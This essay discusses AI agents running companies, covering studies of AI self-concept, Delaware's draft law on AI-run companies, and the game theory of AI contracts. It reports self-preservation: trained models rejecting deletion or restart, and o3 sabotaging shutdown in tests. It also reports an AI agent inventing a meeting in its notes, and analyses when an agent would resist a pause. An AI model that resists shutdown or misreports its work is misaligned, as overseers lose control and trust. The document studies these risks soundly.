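A weaker version of the proposal seems more plausible to me. A fine can work even if the AI systems in an A-corp don't share one will, as long as whoever controls the key loses something it still wants when the fine arrives.

### What a model counts as itself

A keyholder's willingness to trust its copies may depend on what it takes itself to be. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether training can change this. They trained separate versions of five open models to answer questions about what "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its weights, and others learned that they were a running instance, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The training answers described what each kind of self was and when it would end, but didn't include any wish to survive.

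Hao and Ho then gave the models hypothetical decisions. Versions that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete those weights, and versions that identified with their running instance became 52 points more likely to reject a restart. The table gives averages for questions about copies.

| What the model learned that it was | Called an identical copy itself | Accepted replacement by an identical copy | Accepted replacement by an unrelated system | Approved making a copy of itself |
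|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

The answers about identical copies mostly repeat what the models were trained to say. The weights versions, for example, were trained to say that anything with the same weights was them. The willingness to be replaced is more informative, because replacement did not come up in the training answers. The averages for self-copying combine opposite results. Four of the five models became more willing to copy themselves, but Gemma's approval fell from 69% to 12% or less in every version.

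When asked to set up a more capable successor, the untrained models nearly always chose one that would see itself as separate and follow the human operator. Versions that identified with a family, goal or preferences chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves 43% to 48% of the time. None of the models could carry out these choices.

A few words of instruction can also change which model a system says it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models that they were another company's model. In one part of the study, both models were easier to convince that they were Claude than that they were any other model, and the more firmly they identified as Claude, the more they favoured it. Developers may therefore be able to influence how many agents a group of copies contains by training the copies to treat each other as one self or as strangers.

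### An identity kept in a file

An AI can also get its identity from a file it reads at the start of each conversation. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, tested how well this works. They wrote sixteen invented identities, each with a name, a mission, values, a "parent" identity and a way of addressing a human collaborator. They gave each identity to three OpenAI models and asked each model 32 questions in separate conversations, which produced 1,536 responses.

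When the researchers asked directly for the parent's name, the models gave it in all 48 cases. When they asked for four sentences about who the agent was, where it came from, what it was for and how it addressed its collaborator, only one of the 48 answers named the parent, and 14 gave the agent's own name. In a follow-up with eight identities, explicitly asking for each item raised the number of answers containing the agent's name, the parent's name and the form of address from none to seven.

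The models evidently had the information and left it out. That is weak evidence of a missing identity, since a woman asked where she comes from will probably name a town, not her mother. A better test is whether the identity affects what the agent does. On questions about applying its values and habits, average scores ranged from 56% to 83%, depending on the model and the set of identities. Scores for keeping the identity through a long, distracting conversation ranged from 70% to 93%. Another AI graded the answers, and when a Claude model regraded half of them, the average overall score was 12.5 points lower.

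*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns of a related problem, in which an agent keeps describing itself in the same way while the identity that guides its behaviour drifts. This can happen even when the agent can recite a list of its values.

Zhao and Zhao gave the same identities to different models, each starting afresh, so they did not test what happens when a new model takes over an existing agent. That did happen when Anthropic upgraded Claudius, but the upgrades were not a controlled test.

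### A reputation to lose

Even if nobody can say what lasts, an AI may have a public record that it wants to keep. The law professor Wulf Kaal argues, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), that the risk of losing a good record can discourage an AI agent from misconduct. A promise to preserve the record, along with whatever the agent needs to resume work, can also make accepting a temporary pause more attractive than resisting it. The promise works only if enough of what the agent wants can wait, and if the agent will lose its record when caught resisting.

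Suppose the record is worth 100 to an agent now, or 90 if it has to wait through a pause. If the agent resists, there is a 60% chance that someone will catch it and destroy the record, so resisting is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40. Accepting the pause is worth 90 if the record is certain to survive. But if there is a 60% chance that someone will wrongly destroy the record during the pause, accepting is worth 0.4 × 90 = 36, so resisting is better.

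Kaal accepts that an indefinite pause weakens the incentive and can reverse it, because the agent may never get to use its record again. He also accepts that the incentive weakens if a mistake, or a decision by someone who stands to benefit, could destroy the record of an agent that has behaved well, so he thinks it matters who has the power to prevent this. A copy that exists for twenty minutes has little reason to care about resuming later, unless it cares about the system or group that will use the record after it.

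A firm's reputation can outlast its owners, but an AI may find it easier to abandon a bad name and start again. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses when an agent gains by taking what people have entrusted to it, giving up its record and paying for a new identity. Suppose a good record is worth 100, but the agent can buy a new identity for 5 and rebuild an equally good record for 20. Cheating then costs it 25 rather than 100, so it gains by stealing anything worth more than 25. If it can also run several identities at once, it can sacrifice one and keep the others.

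Registers of AI agents already have trouble with false identities. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a system for recording AI agents and their ratings on public blockchains. Most registered identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them, and people were using fake identities to manipulate ratings on all three blockchains studied. The paper's recommendations include accepting feedback only from parties to a verifiable transaction, and making it more expensive to influence a rating when more is at stake. An A-corp with a named owner and its own money would be harder to replace than an anonymous account. If the owner also lost business whenever the A-corp's record suffered, a human would have a reason to protect the record even if the AI had none.

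## Delaware's draft law on companies run by AI

Delaware is considering a type of company much like the A-corp, run by an AI system and owned by a human or corporation. About 2.3 million businesses are legally based in the state, so a new kind of company there could spread quickly. A resolution gave the state's AI Commission until January 2026 to draft legislation, according to Delaware News. The June draft, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, and let approved businesses test it under state supervision.

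Claudius, the office shopkeeper, was ready to sign an onion-price contract that would have bound somebody else. Under the draft law, a contract that an AI made for an AIC would bind the AIC. Courts already enforce deals that software makes, so this is a smaller change than it sounds.

### Deals that software already makes

When a supermarket runs low on soup, its computer may order more from a wholesaler's computer without anybody reading the order. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every American state except New York has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. It calls such programs "electronic agents", but the official commentary describes them as tools, and whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. A federal law from 2000 has a similar rule.

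The model law makes an exception for human mistakes. A person who orders 100 cases of soup from a program when he wanted 10 can cancel if the program gave him no chance to correct the mistake, he reports it promptly and he hasn't used the soup. The business behind the program has no such right. If its software quotes the wrong price, the business will usually have to honour it, unless the customer realised that the price was a mistake.

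That condition is hard to apply when the customer is a program too. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, from Singapore. B2C2 traded on a cryptocurrency exchange that Quoine ran. One night in April 2017, a fault cut the exchange off from outside prices, and most of the usual offers disappeared. Quoine's software then flagged two customers as having borrowed too much, and began buying ether with their bitcoin at whatever price it could get. B2C2's program had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when it had too little market data. The normal price was about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin.

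Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Nobody at either company had been watching when the trades were made, so Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide in 2020 whose knowledge counted. It ruled four to one that the programmer's did. He had picked the fallback price to protect B2C2 in an emergency and had not planned to exploit anyone's mistake, so the contracts stood. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have considered what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. He believed such a trader would have realised that something had gone badly wrong.

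The majority's approach suits programs that only carry out instructions somebody wrote. When a language model sets prices, nobody has written them down in advance, so there may be no programmer whose knowledge could settle the matter.

Even a very capable program is not a legal agent on the traditional view. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law drafted under the direction of the law professor Deborah DeMott, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Legal agency is a relationship between two persons, in which one agrees to act for the other and owes them loyalty. A customer may be able to sue a sales clerk who exceeds her authority, but a program has no money of its own, so calling it an instrument keeps the responsibility with whoever chose to use it.

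A company can therefore already let an AI make its deals, and its shareholders already have limited liability. Some lawyers think the law allows even more. In articles from 2014 onwards, Shawn Bayern described how a founder could set up a limited liability company, adopt an agreement that it will do whatever a certain program decides, and then resign as its only member. Many states dissolve a company that goes too long without members, but Bayern suggested that two such companies could own each other. Lynn LoPucki warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that criminals would be among the first to use such companies, since there would be nobody behind them to punish. According to Government Technology, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said that an AI probably couldn't start an ordinary limited liability company because of the "human touches" in the process.

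### The owner, the AI and the company

An AIC would have exactly one owner, which the draft calls its member. The proposed company law would let a person or a Delaware business own one, but the trial's rules allow only businesses to. One AIC couldn't own another, and an AIC without an owner would have to close, so Bayern's arrangement wouldn't work.

Under the draft, the AI runs the business as its "manager" and is an agent of the company, a legal role that software cannot have on DeMott's account. But the draft gives the AI duties without rights. An operating agreement binds the AI, the company and the owner, but only the company and the owner can enforce it.

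The AI's deals would bind the company as long as they fell within its statement of purpose, a public description of its business. Deals outside that purpose would be riskier for the other side, because the draft presumes that outsiders know everything in the company's public filings. Someone who sold a helicopter to an AIC that exists to sell candles might not be able to argue that the AI seemed to have the authority to buy it. An AIC's owner could limit the manager's powers by filing a form, whereas a Roman shop owner who wanted to stop people from dealing with his manager had to put up a legible notice outside the shop.

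The draft also replaces the Singapore court's approach to knowledge. It presumes that the AI and the company know any fact that the AI holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training", and that the AI intended its actions and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. In a case like B2C2's, a judge would start from what the AI could have worked out, which is a great deal for a model trained on much of the internet. These presumptions let a court treat the AI as an agent in Dennett's sense without first finding beliefs in its weights.

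The AI must document every action in a signed record. Claudius's notes described a meeting that never happened, so an AI's own account may be unreliable. But the owner must also keep the AI's inputs and outputs for at least two years after the trial, and these would show what it had actually been told.

The operating agreement must summarise how the AI works and how its developers trained it. The owner can retrain or replace the AI without changing the agreement, provided the summary is still accurate. If the company loses its AI, the owner runs the business and must appoint another AI within 30 days. The company remains bound by its contracts throughout, so its identity doesn't depend on which model runs it. Customers have no right to see the agreement, and might not learn that the model has been replaced.

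### One contract, from offer to breach

For example, the AI manager of an AIC that sells candles might offer a hotel chain 10,000 of them for $40,000, with delivery and payment on 1 December.

Before the AI starts negotiating, the AIC must tell the hotel chain who owns it, how to complain and when the trial ends. It must also say that Delaware doesn't endorse the trial and that any dispute will go to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court. The hotel chain can take part only because it is a business. The draft limits the trial to dealings with "counterparties" and defines that term to exclude individuals, so Andon Market could not sell to individual customers under these rules.

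The hotel chain accepts. The contract binds the AIC, and the owner isn't a party to it. In November the order drops out of the AI's context window, and the AI sells the candles to a restaurant. The hotel chain has to buy replacements for $65,000, which is $25,000 more than it had agreed to pay. Forgetting a contract is no defence, so the AIC owes the hotel chain the difference.

The draft's capital rules determine whether the AIC can pay. An AIC must be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of business. Its assets must also exceed its debts by more than a minimum amount that the secretary of state would set, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to it. Suppose the minimum is $20,000, and the AIC has assets of $70,000 and other debts of $35,000. The last column shows what would happen if the hotel chain had lost $100,000 instead.

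| | Before the breach | Hotel chain loses $25,000 | Hotel chain loses $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Debts | $35,000 | $60,000 | $135,000 |
| Debts plus the minimum | $55,000 | $80,000 | $155,000 |
| What the owner must add | Nothing | Just over $10,000 | Just over $85,000 |

After the smaller loss, the AIC can still pay everyone it owes but no longer has the required cushion. The owner has a duty to top up the cushion, and the hotel chain can enforce that duty on the AIC's behalf.

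With the larger loss, the same duty would make the owner cover all the AIC's debts. But another clause protects the owner from liability for those debts, including liability "by way of contribution". The hotel chain's lawyers could argue that the owner owes the top-up to the AIC, not its creditors. That reading would leave the owner with hardly any limited liability, but if it is wrong, the duty fails when creditors most need it. The draft also lets the owner dissolve the AIC at any time, and has no rule on whether the top-up duty then ends. Lawmakers could remove much of the uncertainty by capping the duty.

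The owner's protection has other limits. The owner is liable if it uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, which includes conduct it should have known was illegal. It is also liable for letting the AIC do business it should have known was outside the statement of purpose. If the AIC had too little capital when the harm occurred, creditors can argue that it was merely the owner's instrument. An owner that knowingly takes out money the AIC needs has to give it back.

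If the hotel chain had taken the candles and refused to pay, the AI could not have sued, because under the draft "only the member" can start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights. The AI would have had to persuade the owner to go to court, much as Stichus had to rely on his owner. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's main author, nonetheless told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents might file and defend lawsuits.

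### Thirty months and an off switch

The trial would last 30 months, and each business would have at most 24 months to finish its test. The law would expire three years after enactment unless legislators extended it. The owner would have to keep any promises that outlasted the test or find someone else to do so.

Each applicant must swear that it has the "technical and operational ability" to terminate its AI agent at the end of the test, or sooner if the state suspends the test. It must also describe how it would stop unauthorised activity in an emergency, and a state committee must judge the plan sufficient. The draft doesn't require anyone to demonstrate a shutdown, though the committee could make that a condition of approval. A demonstration seems worth having because OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown in most of Palisade Research's tests, but it would not prove much about the applicant's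 ability to stop an agent that had copied itself to somebody else's computer.

If officials have reasonable grounds to suspect misconduct, they can suspend a test at once and order the AIC to dissolve. A supplier that could be dissolved at short notice is less attractive to deal with, and the AIC must warn its customers of this risk before they sign.

### Delaware's critics

The bill had not reached the General Assembly by 19 November (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Legislators are unlikely to consider it before 2027, and it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

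On 26 October James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Matt Meyer for documents on the plan. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Comer announced an investigation into the plan's "potential for harm" and "lack of transparency". According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), he wanted details of safety assessments and of the industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. The law professor Andrew Baker has also criticised the protection for owners as too generous. Quinn points out that, under the draft, Delaware's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records that businesses give the state.

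Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They argue that AI agents will do business regardless of the law, and that a legal form makes their conduct traceable and gives injured parties an entity to sue. Without one, they warn, the business will move offshore. Both have an interest in the outcome. John Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez's office would run the trial. She has also told the AI Commission that the fees would be a "huge benefit" to the state, which already gets about a third of its revenue from companies registered there.

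Their argument supports registration better than it supports limited liability. If the law treats an AI as a tool, an injured party can already sue whoever used it. The difficulty is finding that person, and a public register would help with that whether or not it came with limited liability.

Other states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. These laws don't obviously conflict with Delaware's draft, because the legal person would be the company and not the AI that manages it. However, the draft counts the AI as a "person" when it uses that word for the manager, and opponents could cite this. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would conflict more directly, since it would forbid AI systems to manage companies. Argentina has a plan similar to Delaware's.

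### Would contract rights make AI safer?

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who proposed the A-corp with Yonathan Arbel, have argued for giving some AI systems rights of their own. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) considers a future in which AI systems have goals that conflict with ours and are powerful enough to threaten us. Each side might attack out of fear that the other will attack first.

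| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 instead of 3. A promise of peace changes nothing if either side can break it without penalty.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Humans and AI systems could then trade. If trade is worth an extra 2 to each side, each gets 5 from peace and only 4 from attacking a peaceful partner, so neither gains by attacking first. If each expects the other to attack, though, attacking is still the better choice, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Peace also depends on both sides continuing to gain enough from trade. If humans had so little to offer that trade was worth less than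 1 to the AI, it would do better to attack.

Delaware's trial would not test this idea. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have something to lose, but the AI manager would own nothing and could not go to court. The profits would belong to the owner, whose losses the draft limits. If the owner promised the AI more computing power in return for a good year and then broke the promise, the AI would have no remedy.

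The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre object that AI-run companies could copy themselves and could not be jailed. No company can be jailed, but the people who run one can, which gives them a reason to refuse an illegal order. An AI manager has no such reason. Criminal law would apply in full during the trial period, so prosecutors could still charge the people behind the owner. But prosecutors would often have to prove what those people knew, and the purpose of an AI manager is to spare people from keeping track of its decisions.

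The copying would be manageable during the trial, because each test needs the committee's approval and each company needs an owner and capital. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to make AICs a permanent part of state law if the trial goes well. If ordinary registration then replaced the committee, one owner could set up hundreds of companies with copies of the same AI, and one could fail without affecting the others' money.

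Zucca is concerned about thinly funded entities, a problem much older than AI. Suppose an AIC with $50,000 can take a job that has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000. But the AIC can lose only $50,000, so its expected loss is $500, and a profit of $600 makes the job worthwhile for it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A common remedy is compulsory insurance, since an insurer that had to cover the full $10 million would charge at least $100,000. Delaware's draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but doesn't require it.

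The rule that an AIC needs sufficient capital for its business might help. A court could decide that $50,000 was far too little for such dangerous work and let the victims pursue the owner. But the owner can be another company with limited liability. It has to show adequate capital when it applies, but it may have much less by the time of the accident. This seems to me the most serious weakness in the draft, because it doesn't depend on what AI systems want or how clever they become.

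### Agreements without a court

Programs may be able to bind themselves without a court if they can read each other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). For example, two AI traders might each promise to send the other a valuable file. They would never meet again, and no court would help if one cheated. If the payoffs were those in the table, with sending the file in place of keeping the peace and withholding it in place of attacking, both would ordinarily cheat.

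In Tennenholtz's version, each trader hands its decision to a program, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. One trader submits this program:

If the other program's text is identical to mine, send the file. Otherwise, withhold it.

If the second trader submits the same program, the texts match, both files go out and each trader gets 3. If it submits anything else, the first program withholds its file, and the second trader gets at most 1. Neither trader can gain by switching programs, which is what Tennenholtz means by a program equilibrium. The traders cooperate in a single exchange, without concern for reputation or later punishment. Tennenholtz also proved that suitable programs can support any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself, which here is 1.

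The arrangement fails if one programmer adds a space or renames a variable. The texts then no longer match, so both programs withhold their files, even though they would have behaved identically. Two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium, so the traders have to agree on the right program beforehand.

Later researchers designed programs that respond to what the other program does instead of how its text looks. Mihály Bárász and colleagues (2014) studied one that sends its file if it can prove that the other program will send its own. Two such programs will both send their files, even if their texts differ, rather than wait for each other forever. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic, which states that if a system can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true", it can prove the claim itself. Here, the claim is that both programs will send their files. If it has a proof,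 both programs will find the proof and send their files, so the claim is true. By Löb's theorem, the claim therefore has a proof, which both programs find and act on.

Caspar Oesterheld (2019) found a simpler method. His program sends the file immediately with a small probability, say 1%. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would deal with it, and copies the result. When two copies meet, each simulation starts another, but each level has a 1% chance of stopping, so the chain ends after about 100 levels on average. The last program sends its file, and every program above it does the same. A trader that always cheats gets 4 in the 1% of cases when Oesterheld's program sends the file immediately and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.03, while an honest trader gets 3.

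All these programs depend on each trader running the code it has shown. A cheat could show one program and run another, so somebody has to operate a machine that both sides trust. Language models pose a further problem, because reading billions of weights doesn't reveal what a model will do. Two traders could check that they had the same weights, but copies of one model may act differently if they have different instructions or memories. The traders would have to compare those too, and a business may not want to reveal its instructions.

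Public blockchains offer one version of the trusted machine. Anybody can read a program stored there, and thousands of computers check that it runs as written. In 2016 investors put about $150 million into the DAO, an investment fund run by such a program on the Ethereum network. An attacker found a flaw in the code and took about a third of the money. Some users thought the result should stand because the code had run as written. Most participants disagreed and changed the network's records to return the investors' money.
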